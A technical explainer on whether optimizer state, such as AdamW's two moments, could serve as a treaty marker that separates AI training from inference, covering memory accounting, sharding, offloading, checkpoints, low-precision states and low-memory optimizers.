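# Optimizer State as a Legal and Physical Marker of Neural Network Training

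## What is optimizer state, and why might a treaty look for it?

Optimizer state is the set of numbers, apart from the neural network's weights, that a training algorithm carries from one step to the next. AdamW, the standard optimizer for large language models, keeps two such numbers for every weight it trains. A model that only answers requests needs neither, so an international agreement that limits training could use optimizer state as a test. An inspector who finds it in a machine's memory has some reason to think that the machine is training a model. No known treaty draft or law uses this test.

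An agreement that limits training but permits inference (running a finished model for its users, also called serving) needs a test to distinguish them, because the same chips do both. An accelerator that trains a model in March can serve it in April, so counting chips cannot verify compliance. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the case for verifying rules on large training runs. He compared the problem with nuclear energy, where the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or weapons material and international inspectors check which. His scheme has a Prover, more usually called the operator, who runs the chips, and a Verifier, who checks compliance and does not trust the operator's word. Shavit assumes the operator may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant.

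Shavit's design relies on the weights. Firmware on each chip saves a snapshot of them at random moments, and the operator must later produce a record of the training run that explains the snapshot. But the chips also do unrelated work such as climate modelling, and he saw "no straightforward way" to determine whether a given chip was running a training job. He thought inference was one of the easier cases, since a verifier could also take snapshots of a served model's weights and check them afterwards.

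Later writers have looked for differences that show up without such a reconstruction. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, listed several, including the bandwidth between servers, sudden swings in power across many chips, and the repeated modification of weights in memory. They rated the last idea as medium feasibility and said it was unclear how to implement it or how reliable it would be. Their list omits optimizer state, although it changes in memory as often as the weights do. The wider field is also young. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, described six layers of verification for declared and undeclared uses of chips, and warned that many of the technologies involved do not yet exist or have not faced serious attack.

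### One step of training

Training repeats one cycle thousands or millions of times. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides the cycle into three phases.

In the forward pass, the program runs a batch of examples through the network's layers and compares the output with the desired output to get a single number, the loss. In the backward pass, the program works from the loss back through the layers to compute the gradient, which measures, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. In the optimizer update, the program changes the weights.

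Inference runs only forward passes, with no optimizer update, so the weights do not change. *MONET* (2026) points out that memory use also differs because training must keep most of the forward pass's intermediate results for the backward pass, while inference can usually discard them once later layers have used them. A language model generating text does keep a KV cache between tokens, but this cache holds the keys and values of earlier tokens and is not used to change the model.

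Whether anything besides the weights must survive from one cycle to the next depends on the rule for the update. Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers, writes the general case as a function of the current weights, the gradient and the state. The simplest rule, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), has no state:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient at that step, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The program can discard the gradient after applying it.

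SGD with momentum adds a running total of past gradients, $u_t$, in which older gradients count for less and less:

$$u_t = \beta\, u_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, u_t$$

The decay rate $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. The program now has to store one extra number per weight, because $u_t$ depends on $u_{t-1}$.

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, stores two:

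$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The first moment, $m_t$, is a running average of the gradient, and the second moment, $v_t$, is a running average of its square. Their decay rates are $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small in the early steps, and the versions with hats correct for this. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggested $\eta = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. AdamW, the variant that Ranganath still describes as the reference optimizer for language models, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but it stores the same two moments.

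### What has to survive between steps

An example with one weight shows why the moments cannot be dropped. Suppose the weight starts at 0.5, its gradient is 2 at the first step and −1 at the second, and the optimizer uses Kingma and Ba's settings.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the step | 0.500000 | 0.499000 |
| Gradient $g$ | 2 | −1 |
| First moment $m$ | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Second moment $v$ | 0.004 | 0.004996 |
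| Corrected first moment $\hat m$ | 2 | 0.4211 |
| Corrected second moment $\hat v$ | 4 | 2.4992 |
| Change in the weight | −0.001000 | −0.000266 |
| Weight after the step | 0.499000 | 0.498734 |

At step 2 the first moment is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.08, and the second is 0.999 × 0.004 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.004996. The 0.2 and the 0.004 come from step 1, and nobody could work them out from the weight (0.499) or the new gradient. The new gradient alone would raise the weight, but the weight keeps falling because the first moment is still positive after the larger gradient at step 1. If the operator had wiped both moments and restarted the step count, the same gradient would have raised the weight by 0.001, back to 0.5.

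In a real run, the optimizer keeps both moments for every weight it trains, and they stay in storage until the run ends. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) describes a small network for recognising handwritten digits that trains on an Apple chip. The weights and both moments stay in buffers on the device from one step to the next, while the host computer sends only the new batch of examples and the learning rate. Intermediate results and gradients exist only for part of each step, but the moments persist throughout. This is much of the reason they would be useful to an inspector, who could arrive between any two phases of a step and still find them somewhere.

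Optimizer state also measurably affects what a network learns. In experiments with image classifiers, *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD* (2026) found that the effect of a fixed stretch of training depended on what came just before it. It also found that optimizer state amplified this dependence and that a simple reset of the optimizer's buffers neutralised it. This influence on training gives a verifier a reason to look for optimizer state, but an operator can clear it with one command.

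### Why the averages help, and how far back they reach

A gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data. The first moment smooths out some of that noise. The second moment adjusts for differences in gradient size between weights. Some weights routinely receive far larger gradients than others, but plain SGD applies the same learning rate to all of them. Ranganath considers this a serious limitation in language models, where different groups of weights can have very different gradients. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradients, so multiplying all the gradients by a hundred would leave the steps almost unchanged.

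Kingma and Ba liken the ratio $\hat m_t/\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ to a signal-to-noise ratio. It is close to 1 or −1 when recent gradients agree, so the weight moves by about the full learning rate, but both the ratio and the step shrink towards zero when the gradients conflict. In the worked example, the ratio fell from 1 to about 0.27 after the gradient changed sign.

How much this helps depends on the problem. In Kingma and Ba's tests, Adam did about as well as SGD with momentum at classifying handwritten digits with a simple linear model. It did better on film reviews, where many weights rarely receive a gradient because each review contains only a few of the 10,000 words in the vocabulary. Their proof of convergence covers convex problems, which have no misleading local minima, and they said that it does not extend to neural networks. The case for Adam in large models is therefore empirical,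 and an operator has no mathematical need to keep two moments. Some methods keep none. In the memory measurements of *SignMuon* (2026), an optimizer called SignSGD stored no state while training GPT-2 family models.

The decay rates determine how much gradient history the moments hold. A gradient from $k$ steps ago enters the average with weight $(1-\beta)\beta^k$. After about $1/(1-\beta)$ steps, this weight has fallen to some 37% of the newest gradient's weight, so $1/(1-\beta)$ is a rough measure of how many steps the average spans. That is 10 steps at a decay rate of 0.9, 20 at 0.95 and 1,000 at 0.999. An operator who wipes the state loses this history, and the run needs time to rebuild it. Training can continue in the meantime because the correction terms allow for a fresh start, but the moments are based on fewer gradients.

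### Two claims and a standard

The proposal to use optimizer state as a treaty test combines two claims that can easily pass for one.

The physical claim is that training leaves state that a verifier can observe. Adam stores moments by construction, but plain SGD keeps no optimizer state. Whether a verifier can observe Adam's moments depends on access. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that even the distinctive network traffic of a training cluster stays on the site's internal network, where it can't be seen from outside. The moments are harder still to reach because they are in memory that the operator controls. Physical sensors may bypass that control, but what they detect need not be the state. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamps a probe to a chip's power supply and counts a five-second window as training if it contains at least one complete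 optimizer step, a criterion he takes from Gargiulo and Kulp. Plain SGD also meets that criterion, so evidence of an update is not automatically evidence of stored optimizer state.

The legal claim is that the presence of optimizer state should define regulated training or prove it. If the definition requires state, the agreement doesn't cover training an enormous model with plain SGD, which keeps no state. The agreement could instead define training some other way and treat any moments discovered as evidence of it, which the operator might still rebut.

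Either version can fail even if the physical claim is true. A university group that adapts a small model with AdamW has both moments in memory, yet Shavit's framework deliberately excludes small-scale training. The rules he has in mind depend on things like total computation, the content of the training data or the finished model's performance on tests. The moments are a poor guide to any of these. They take up the same space after ten steps as after a million, because their size depends on the number of weights being trained (about 8 gigabytes per billion weights in the usual format, by Ranganath's count).

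The LessWrong post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* expresses doubt that knowing how computing is split between training and inference would be enough to stop covert development, even if a verifier knew the split exactly. It calls for evidence about each individual workload. This doubt is an expectation rather than a demonstrated result, and it applies most strongly to agreements with detailed rules on what may be trained. If an agreement simply banned training at sites that declare only inference, the split would be most of what a verifier needed to know. Optimizer state could also help a verifier check individual workloads, since *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a system that saves it so that a verifier can re-run a disputed update.

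A marker's usefulness depends on how often it appears in permitted work, how often it is missing from regulated training, and how much an operator gives up by avoiding it.

False positives matter more than it may seem, because violations should be rare. Suppose that one chip in a thousand is doing forbidden training and that 1% of the permitted chips show the marker. Inspectors would then find the marker on about ten permitted chips for every chip doing forbidden training, so the marker may justify a closer look but proves very little.

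Current practice is a poor guide to the second quantity, the miss rate under the rule. AdamW's dominance suggests that few large runs lack moments today, but operators chose AdamW when no rule penalised the choice. The operator in Shavit's model breaks the rule only where it can look compliant, so an agreement that names optimizer state gives that operator a reason to pick a method without it. The miss rate therefore depends on the third quantity, how much an operator loses by avoiding optimizer state.

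*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives all three figures for a different marker, the rhythm of training steps in a data centre's power draw. On simulated power data, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective evasion, extreme variation in the amount of work per step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of these runs over a whole day. The evasion did not slow the chips down, but in small training experiments it took between 93% and 267% more computation to reach the same loss, which a measure of speed alone would have missed.

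The extra cost needed to deter cheating depends on who might cheat. Scher and Thiergart, who focus on well-resourced states, treat a 20% increase in the cost of training as affordable. If dropping Adam's moments adds less than that, a state that wants to hide its training would have little reason to keep them.

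## How much memory does optimizer state take, and does it stand out?

Adam's two moments usually take up more memory than the model being trained. Published figures range from two to six times the model's size, depending on what each source counts and compares. However, a server that only runs a model also fills its memory, so size alone does not make the moments conspicuous.

### Sixteen bytes per weight

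*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft paper on fitting large models into limited memory, gives the standard account of how much memory training takes. It assumes mixed-precision training, in which the forward and backward passes use 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each) for speed and the optimizer uses 32-bit numbers (FP32, 4 bytes each) for accuracy. Each weight needs 2 bytes for itself, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a master weight (a 32-bit copy of the weight) and 4 for each of the two moments.

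The master weight exists because rounding to 16 bits erases small updates. In the worked example above, the second step lowered a weight of about 0.499 by 0.000266. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values just below 0.5 are about 0.002 apart, so the program would round the weight back to its old value after each such step, no matter how many steps it took.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, the account gives these totals:

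| | Bytes per weight | 70 billion weights | Needed for serving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (16-bit) | 2 | 140 GB | Yes |
| Gradients | 2 | 140 GB | No |
| Master weights | 4 | 280 GB | No |
| Moments | 8 | 560 GB | No |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB | |

The commonly quoted multiples all follow from this table. *SAGE* (Lee and Kim, 2026) puts AdamW's state at twice the size of the model, which is right if the weights and moments have the same precision. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) counts three numbers per weight for AdamW and one for plain SGD because it includes the weight itself. The moments take up 8 of the 16 bytes per weight, so they double the memory that training would otherwise need. For an inspector trying to distinguish training from serving, the most useful comparison is that the moments take four times as much space as the 2-byte weights a server loads.

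The sixfold figure comes from counting master weights as optimizer state, as Rajbhandari and colleagues do. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) follows the same convention. Counting master weights this way raises the state from 8 bytes per weight to 12, or from 560 GB to 840 GB in the example. Treaty drafters would have to choose between the two counts, since an operator could train with plain SGD and still keep master weights.

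Even a total of 16 bytes per weight can be made up of different parts. *FP8-LM* (2023) reaches it by counting 4 bytes for gradients and not listing 16-bit weights separately. Both versions include 8 bytes for moments, which roughly matches measurements. Lee and Kim measured 9.8 GB of optimizer memory for AdamW on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, compared with the 10.4 GB expected at 8 bytes per weight. Mukherjee and colleagues saved 15.7 GB by replacing AdamW with SGD on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, somewhat more than the expected 13.6 GB.

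The account leaves out activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, which can be much larger than the optimizer state. For a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, Rajbhandari and colleagues put the table's four items at 24 GB or more and the activations at about 60 GB, with batches of 32 sequences of a thousand tokens each. A program can discard most activations and recompute them during the backward pass. Here that would reduce the activations to about 8 GB but require 33% more computation.

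*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), by NVIDIA engineers, breaks down memory use for a far larger model, DeepSeek-V3. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. It uses 37 billion of its 685 billion weights for each token, but the optimizer has to keep state for all 685 billion. With the model spread over 256 chips, the master weights and moments took 32.1 GB per chip, or 16% of the 199.5 GB total. Activations took 131 GB. An H100 has only 80 GB, so an operator using that chip would have to reduce the total, and the engineers treat activations as the first thing to cut.

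The optimizer in *AF-Muon* (2026) needed 18–22% less state than a comparable one, but peak memory fell by a smaller proportion because activations and temporary buffers dominated memory use. How full a chip's memory is would therefore be a poor measure of how much optimizer state it holds, even if an inspector already knew the chip was being used for training.

### A server full of cache

Serving has its own large data structure, the KV cache. Suppose that the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of size 128, and stores the cache in 2-byte numbers. Each token then needs a key and a value in every head of every layer:

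$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.33 \text{ MB}$$

At that rate, 560 GB holds about 1.7 million tokens. Thirteen conversations of 131,000 tokens each would fill it, as would 1,700 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. A server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB of memory, with 500 GB left after loading the weights. An operator who wants to serve as many users as possible will give most of that to the cache. One ordinary inference server can therefore hold a cache nearly as large as the whole model's moments.

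Newer models need less cache per token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a main cache of 890 bytes per token, 437 times smaller than in DeepSeek's first model, which implies about 0.39 MB per token for the older model. At 890 bytes per token, 560 GB would hold about 630 million tokens, or more than 600 conversations at the model's maximum length of a million tokens. An inspector who knew the model and its traffic could reasonably ask why a server needed so much memory. But the developers compressed the cache because its size limited how many requests they could serve, so operators have good reason to fill the freed space with more or longer conversations.

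A server's memory capacity can sometimes rule out training a given model. At 16 bytes per parameter, training the 70-billion-parameter model takes 1,120 GB, and the eight-chip server has only 640 GB. This reasoning fails if the operator compresses the data or can use memory outside the server, and both are common practice. Full memory also doesn't prove that a server is training a model.

Optimizer state differs from an inference server's cache more in structure than in volume. Adam stores two moments for every weight, so an 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix comes with two more matrices of the same dimensions. The moments stay the same size, whereas a cache grows and shrinks with traffic. Adam also rewrites every entry at every step, because the old averages decay even when the new gradient is zero. A server normally writes a cache entry once, when it processes the token, and then only reads it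 until discarding it. The second moment also contains no negative values, because it is an average of squares.

None of these features is completely reliable. Caches can last a long time too. DeepSeek's system keeps some of them in server memory or on solid-state disks so that later requests with the same opening can reuse them. Some training software also changes the layout of the moments. NVIDIA's software can join all the weights in one part of a model into a single list and cut it into unequal pieces, so a chip's share of the state may not have the dimensions of any matrix.

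Training creates other data that look like moments. While training DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek kept a running average of the weights in server memory and updated it after each step, to estimate how well the model would perform later in training. Like a moment, this average has one number for each weight and persists between steps, but the optimizer does not use it. An inspector who mistook it for a moment would still correctly conclude that the machine was training a model.

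### One model on a thousand chips

The 560 GB of moments would not fit on any one chip described above, and large runs split them across many chips. In the simplest form of data-parallel training, every chip keeps a full copy of the weights, gradients and optimizer state, and works on its own part of the batch. Rajbhandari and colleagues replaced these copies with sharding. With the least sharding, each chip keeps the moments and master weights for only one slice of the model, updates that slice and sends the new weights to the other chips. Sharding the gradients as well requires no extra communication. Sharding the weights too adds about 50% to the communication but divides all 16 bytes per parameter among the chips.

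Split across 1,024 chips, the 840 GB of moments and master weights in the example take up about 0.8 GB per chip. This is 1% of an 80 GB chip's memory, and no more than the cache for about 2,500 tokens, the length of a magazine article. A larger model takes more memory on each chip. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that a model with a trillion parameters needs about 16 TB for weights, gradients and optimizer state, or 16 GB on each of 1,024 chips.

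Adding up memory use across the cluster counts all 840 GB of the sharded optimizer state, but it also counts everything else in memory. The same 1,024 chips, arranged as 128 inference servers for the 70-billion-parameter model, would have room for 64,000 GB of cache, and the optimizer state would amount to 1.3% of that. A verifier therefore learns little from the total and would need to recognise the state by its structure.

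Operators shard to fit larger models into memory. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes sharding as standard practice at well-resourced organisations, the ones that a limit on large training runs would mostly concern. An inspector should therefore expect each device to hold only a small part of the optimizer state, even when the operator has nothing to hide.

### State that leaves the accelerator

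Offloading moves optimizer state off the accelerator for all or part of each step. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) brought the technique to models with billions of parameters. *Systems for Parallel and Distributed Large-Model Deep Learning Training* (2023) describes how it works with Adam. The server's ordinary memory holds the 32-bit weights and the moments, so the accelerator does not need to store the moments. The accelerator holds 16-bit weights, computes the gradients, and passes them to the server's main processor, which runs the optimizer update and sends back the new weights.

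A newer method keeps the update on the accelerator, where it runs faster. The forward and backward passes do not use the moments and master weights, so NVIDIA's software moves them to server memory after each update and fetches them back before the next one. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that for DeepSeek-V3 this saves 15–20 GB per chip, about half or more of the memory that this data occupied, and adds 0.1–0.2 seconds per step. Offloading used to slow training much more. In 2019, Rajbhandari and colleagues noted that moving data between processors could take up to half of the training time in earlier schemes. NVIDIA's newer machines have a fast direct link between the accelerator and the server's processor, and the transfer can overlap with computation.

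An inspector who examines only the accelerators during a forward pass, when the optimizer state is offloaded to server memory, could find little or none of it. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues note that the state can also be offloaded to solid-state disks, so a complete search would have to cover those disks.

### Checkpoints and serving copies

A checkpoint stores a long-lived copy of the optimizer state. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues count 12 bytes per weight in a standard Adam checkpoint, 4 for the weight at full precision and 8 for the moments. The checkpoint omits gradients and activations because the next training step recomputes them. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this gives 840 GB, six times the 140 GB of a 16-bit serving copy.

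This ratio is useful only to an inspector who knows how many weights the model has, because an 840 GB file could also be a serving copy of a model with 420 billion parameters. Compression narrows the gap. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues propose a format that needs 5 bytes per weight, or 350 GB here. An operator can also save the weights without the moments, and would lose nothing by this if they only wanted to store or serve the model.

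Despite these limits, a checkpoint avoids some difficulties of searching live memory because it remains after a training step ends and preserves the state of the whole model, though often in many files. However, saved optimizer moments are evidence only that someone trained the model at some time, possibly on other machines. Moments that change from minute to minute show that training is under way.

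### What recent runs store

The 2019 account now overstates the size of the moments in many large runs. DeepSeek stored both of AdamW's moments in BF16 when it trained DeepSeek-V3, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports no observable loss of performance. The master weights and gradients stayed in FP32. Together, the two BF16 moments take 4 bytes per weight, or about 2.7 TB for a model with 685 billion weights, compared with 5.5 TB in FP32.

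Low precision suits the moments better than the weights because the program uses the moments only to compute each update. NVIDIA's software stores them in 16 or even 8 bits, converts them to 32 bits for that computation, and then compresses the updated values again. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) found that BF16 storage halved the memory for optimizer state without slowing training.

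Storing optimizer state in 8 bits is harder. *FP8-LM* kept the first moment in 8 bits but used more precision for the second. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues compressed both by first applying a simple formula to each value, to spread the values more evenly over the 256 levels that 8 bits allow. They saw no measurable loss of quality on a set of standard vision and language tasks, though training diverged when they left this step out.

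| Format of the two moments | Bytes per weight | 70 billion weights | Compared with 16-bit serving weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 560 GB | 4 times |
| BF16 | 4 | 280 GB | 2 times |
| 8-bit, with scale factors | about 2.1 | about 149 GB | 1.1 times |

The ratios in the last column also depend on how the operator serves the model, and they double if the serving copy has 8-bit weights. The result of a rule that treated "four times the size of the model" as the sign of training would therefore depend on two choices of number format as well as on whether training took place.

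The rest of the 16 bytes can also shrink. *M+Adam* (2026) lists a version of AdamW that drops the 32-bit master weights and rounds each new weight up or down at random, so that small updates survive on average. With BF16 moments, it stores 6 bytes per weight between steps. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues replace the master weight with a 16-bit weight and an 8-bit correction, and reduce AdamW's total from 16 bytes per weight to 7, including gradients. This cut the peak memory for fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters from 175 to 113 gibibytes. If the 7-byte figure held for a model with 70 billion parameters, the total would be 490 GB. Training would then fit on the eight-chip server that seemed too small for it, with 150 GB left for activations.

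Some large training runs no longer keep a second moment for most weights. DeepSeek trained *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) with Muon, an optimizer that needs only a running average of the gradient, and designed the image encoder of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to work with Muon too. Muon also affects how optimizer state is laid out, because it computes each update from a whole matrix of gradients. This conflicts with sharding that cuts matrices into pieces, so DeepSeek had to change how it divided the work. DeepSeek publishes its methods, and companies that keep theirs secret may do otherwise.

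*Motif 3* (2026) describes a run that combined a smaller optimizer state with offloading. Its main optimizer was also Muon, which stores one average per weight. The software moved these averages to server memory after every step and reloaded them only when the next update needed them, so the accelerators held none of Muon's state during most of each step. The developers did this to stay within their chips' memory. An inspector who found no Muon state on the chips therefore could not conclude that the developers were innocent or that they were hiding something.

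## Which optimizers keep little or no state?

Plain SGD and sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient, keep no state. Most other alternatives to Adam only shrink the state, and many still store one number per weight. Several recent methods store nothing for most of the network but keep moments for the layers that handle its vocabulary, because training goes badly otherwise.

The comparisons below all use the same matrix of 8,192 rows and 28,672 columns, a realistic size for a feed-forward layer in a 70-billion-parameter model. Each row corresponds to one input and each column to one output. The matrix has 234,881,024 weights, so Adam keeps 469,762,048 numbers for it, or 1.9 GB in FP32. In the formulas, $W$ is the matrix, $G$ is its gradient, $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of rows and columns, and $M$ and $V$ are the first and second moments for the whole matrix.

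### Fewer bits per moment

An operator can keep Adam's update rule but store the moments less precisely. *8-bit Optimizers via Block-wise Quantization* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that splits each moment into blocks of 2,048 numbers and divides every number by the largest absolute value in its block. The method rounds each result to the nearest of 256 fixed levels and stores that level's index in one byte. It also stores one scale factor per block. For each update, it converts the stored values back to 32 bits one at a time inside the processor, so a full 32-bit copy never sits in memory.

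An extreme value stretches the scale of only its own block, which leaves fewer useful levels for the other 2,047 numbers in that block. The levels are unevenly spaced because second moments in a language model vary by three to five orders of magnitude. For the example matrix, the program stores 470 million one-byte indices and 229,376 scale factors. Dettmers and colleagues kept 32-bit moments for the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, because this made training more stable.

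Li, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Memory Efficient Optimizers with 4-bit States*, reduced optimizer state to 4 bits per number, which allows only 16 levels. This worked fairly well for the first moment with smaller blocks of 128 numbers, but not for the second moment, because Adam divides by its square root. If a small second moment rounds to zero, only the tiny constant $\epsilon$ is left in the denominator and the step becomes enormous. They therefore removed the zero level, making the lowest level one sixteenth of the scale. In one fine-tuning test, a third of the runs were unstable when the 8-bit method was simply cut to 4 bits, and none were after the zero level was removed.

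Both methods store the state at lower precision but keep its structure. Each moment still has one entry per weight, so an inspector looking for arrays with as many entries as the model has weights would find two, each a quarter or an eighth of the usual size.

### One second moment for many weights

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adam-mini*, asked whether every weight needs its own second moment. Their optimizer divides the weights into blocks and keeps one second moment, $v_b$, for each block:

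$$v_b \leftarrow \beta_2 v_b + (1-\beta_2)\,\text{mean}(g_b^2)$$

Here $g_b$ is the block's part of the gradient. Suppose a block has three weights whose second moments would be 9, 1 and 2. Adam would divide their steps by the square roots, 3, 1 and about 1.4, while Adam-mini takes the mean, 4, and divides all three steps by its square root, 2.

Zhang and colleagues based the choice of blocks on the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the slope of the loss for one weight changes when another weight changes. In neural networks, most of the large entries link weights in the same small group, so the optimizer treats each group as a block with its own step size. In a feed-forward matrix, a group is all the weights that lead to one output. The example matrix therefore needs 28,672 second moments, plus the complete first moment. Coarser blocks that followed the default divisions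 in PyTorch, the standard training software, made training unstable in a billion-parameter model.

*AdamPM* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead shares second moments within groups of adjacent weights, so the program needs no information about what each matrix does. With groups of $s$ weights, it stores $mn(1+1/s)$ numbers. For the example matrix, groups of eight require 264 million numbers, 235 million of them for the first moment. The program must average the squared gradients within each group before it updates the running average. If it updated the running average first, it would have to keep a full-sized one and would save no memory.

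Neither method shrinks the first moment, so sharing second moments can cut Adam's state by at most half. Ji and colleagues tried pooling first moments too, and the models became substantially worse. The sign of a first moment sets the direction in which its weight moves, and neighbouring values with opposite signs can cancel when averaged. Second moments affect only the size of the step, and a rough value is often enough for that.

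### Row and column sums

Adafactor, which Shazeer and Stern (2018), in *Adafactor*, introduced, replaces the second moment with its row and column sums. They looked for one non-negative number $a_i$ per row and one $b_j$ per column, such that the products $a_i b_j$ come as close as possible to the true entries $V_{ij}$. They measured closeness by the I-divergence, which is zero for a perfect match and positive otherwise:

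$$\sum_{i,j}\left(V_{ij}\log\frac{V_{ij}}{a_i b_j} - V_{ij} + a_i b_j\right)$$

Let $R_i$ be the sum of row $i$, $C_j$ the sum of column $j$, and $S$ the sum of all the entries. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $a_i$ is zero:

$$-\frac{R_i}{a_i} + \sum_j b_j = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a_i \sum_j b_j = R_i$$

By the same reasoning, $b_j \sum_i a_i = C_j$. Multiplying the two results gives $a_i b_j = R_i C_j / (\sum_i a_i \sum_j b_j)$. Adding up $a_i \sum_j b_j = R_i$ over all the rows shows that the denominator equals $S$. The best estimate is therefore

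$$\hat V_{ij} = \frac{R_i\, C_j}{S}$$

Statisticians use the same formula for the expected counts in a two-way table whose rows and columns are independent. It is exact when every row of $V$ is a multiple of the same pattern. Otherwise it loses detail, as a matrix of four weights shows:

| | True second moments | Adafactor's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 9, 1 | 8.33, 1.67 |
| Row 2 | 1, 1 | 1.67, 0.33 |

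The row sums are 10 and 2, the column sums are also 10 and 2, and the total is 12. The estimate for the bottom-right weight is 2 × 2 / 12 = 0.33, but the true value is 1. Adafactor divides by the square root of the estimate, so the step is 1.7 times as large as it would be with the true value.

Sums have a practical advantage over other ways to compress a matrix because the program can update them without ever storing $V$. The row sums of a running average equal the running average of the row sums, so the program can add each new squared gradient to the sums and discard it. For the example matrix, the program stores 8,192 row sums and 28,672 column sums, or 36,864 numbers instead of about 235 million. In FP32, they take up 147 kilobytes instead of 940 megabytes.

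This saving covers only the second moment. Shazeer and Stern removed the first moment by setting its decay rate to zero, but training then collapsed unless the learning rate rose gradually at the start. Without this warm-up, the score on a translation task fell from 23.1 to 0.1 on a 100-point scale. They restored stability by capping the size of each update and by discounting old gradients faster in the second moment early in training. An operator can keep momentum, but must then store its 235 million numbers. An inspector therefore cannot tell from the name "Adafactor" alone how much state to expect. Li and colleagues combine a 4-bit first moment with a factored second moment.

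### A projection of the gradient

GaLore keeps both of Adam's moments, but for a smaller matrix. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GaLore*, argue that the gradients of large weight matrices become close to low-rank during training, which means that a few directions account for most of their content. The program finds the $r$ strongest directions, stores them as the columns of an $m \times r$ matrix $P$, and runs Adam on the gradient's components along them:

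$$Q_t = P^\top G_t, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, P\,\text{Adam}(Q_t)$$

The projected gradient $Q_t$ has only $r$ rows. With $r = 256$, it has 7.3 million entries for the example matrix, so the two moments need 14.7 million numbers. Storing $P$ takes another 2.1 million, which brings the total to 16.8 million, or 3.6% of what Adam would keep. *GaLore 2* (2025) gives the general count as $2nr + mr$.

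If $P$ never changed, the weights could move in only 256 directions for the whole run. The program therefore recomputes $P$ about every 200 steps, which lets the total change in the weights reach full rank. It still discards the part of the current gradient outside the chosen directions. *Fira* (2024) attributes GaLore's weaker results to this omission and adds the discarded part back. Finding the directions also takes time because it requires a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate directions and their strengths.

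APOLLO uses a random projection, which takes much less compute. *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design* (Glentis, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that APOLLO runs Adam on the projected gradient only to find out how much Adam would enlarge or shrink it, then rescales the full gradient by that factor. The update can therefore go in any direction, but all the weights in one column share a factor, so APOLLO gives up separate step sizes for individual weights, as Adam-mini does.

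The program can regenerate a random projection from a short seed, which leaves $2nr$ numbers to store, or 14.7 million for the example matrix at rank 256. APOLLO-Mini uses rank 1 and a single factor for the whole matrix, so it needs only about 57,000. According to *DACTYL* (2025), a paper on text written by language models, APOLLO-Mini can train a model with 7 billion parameters in under 20 GB, compared with 58 GB for AdamW. The paper predicts that this will help people with little computing power adapt open models for harmful purposes. They would use APOLLO-Mini because they lack memory, whether or not any treaty mentioned optimizer state.

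### One moment instead of two

Lion keeps the first moment and drops the second. Lee and Kim give its rule as

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\text{sign}\big(\beta_1 M_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)G_t\big), \qquad M_t = \beta_2 M_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)G_t$$

Lion moves every weight up or down by exactly the learning rate. It does not adjust for how noisy a weight's gradient is, and Lee and Kim think this limits how high the learning rate can be set. Lion stores 235 million numbers for the example matrix.

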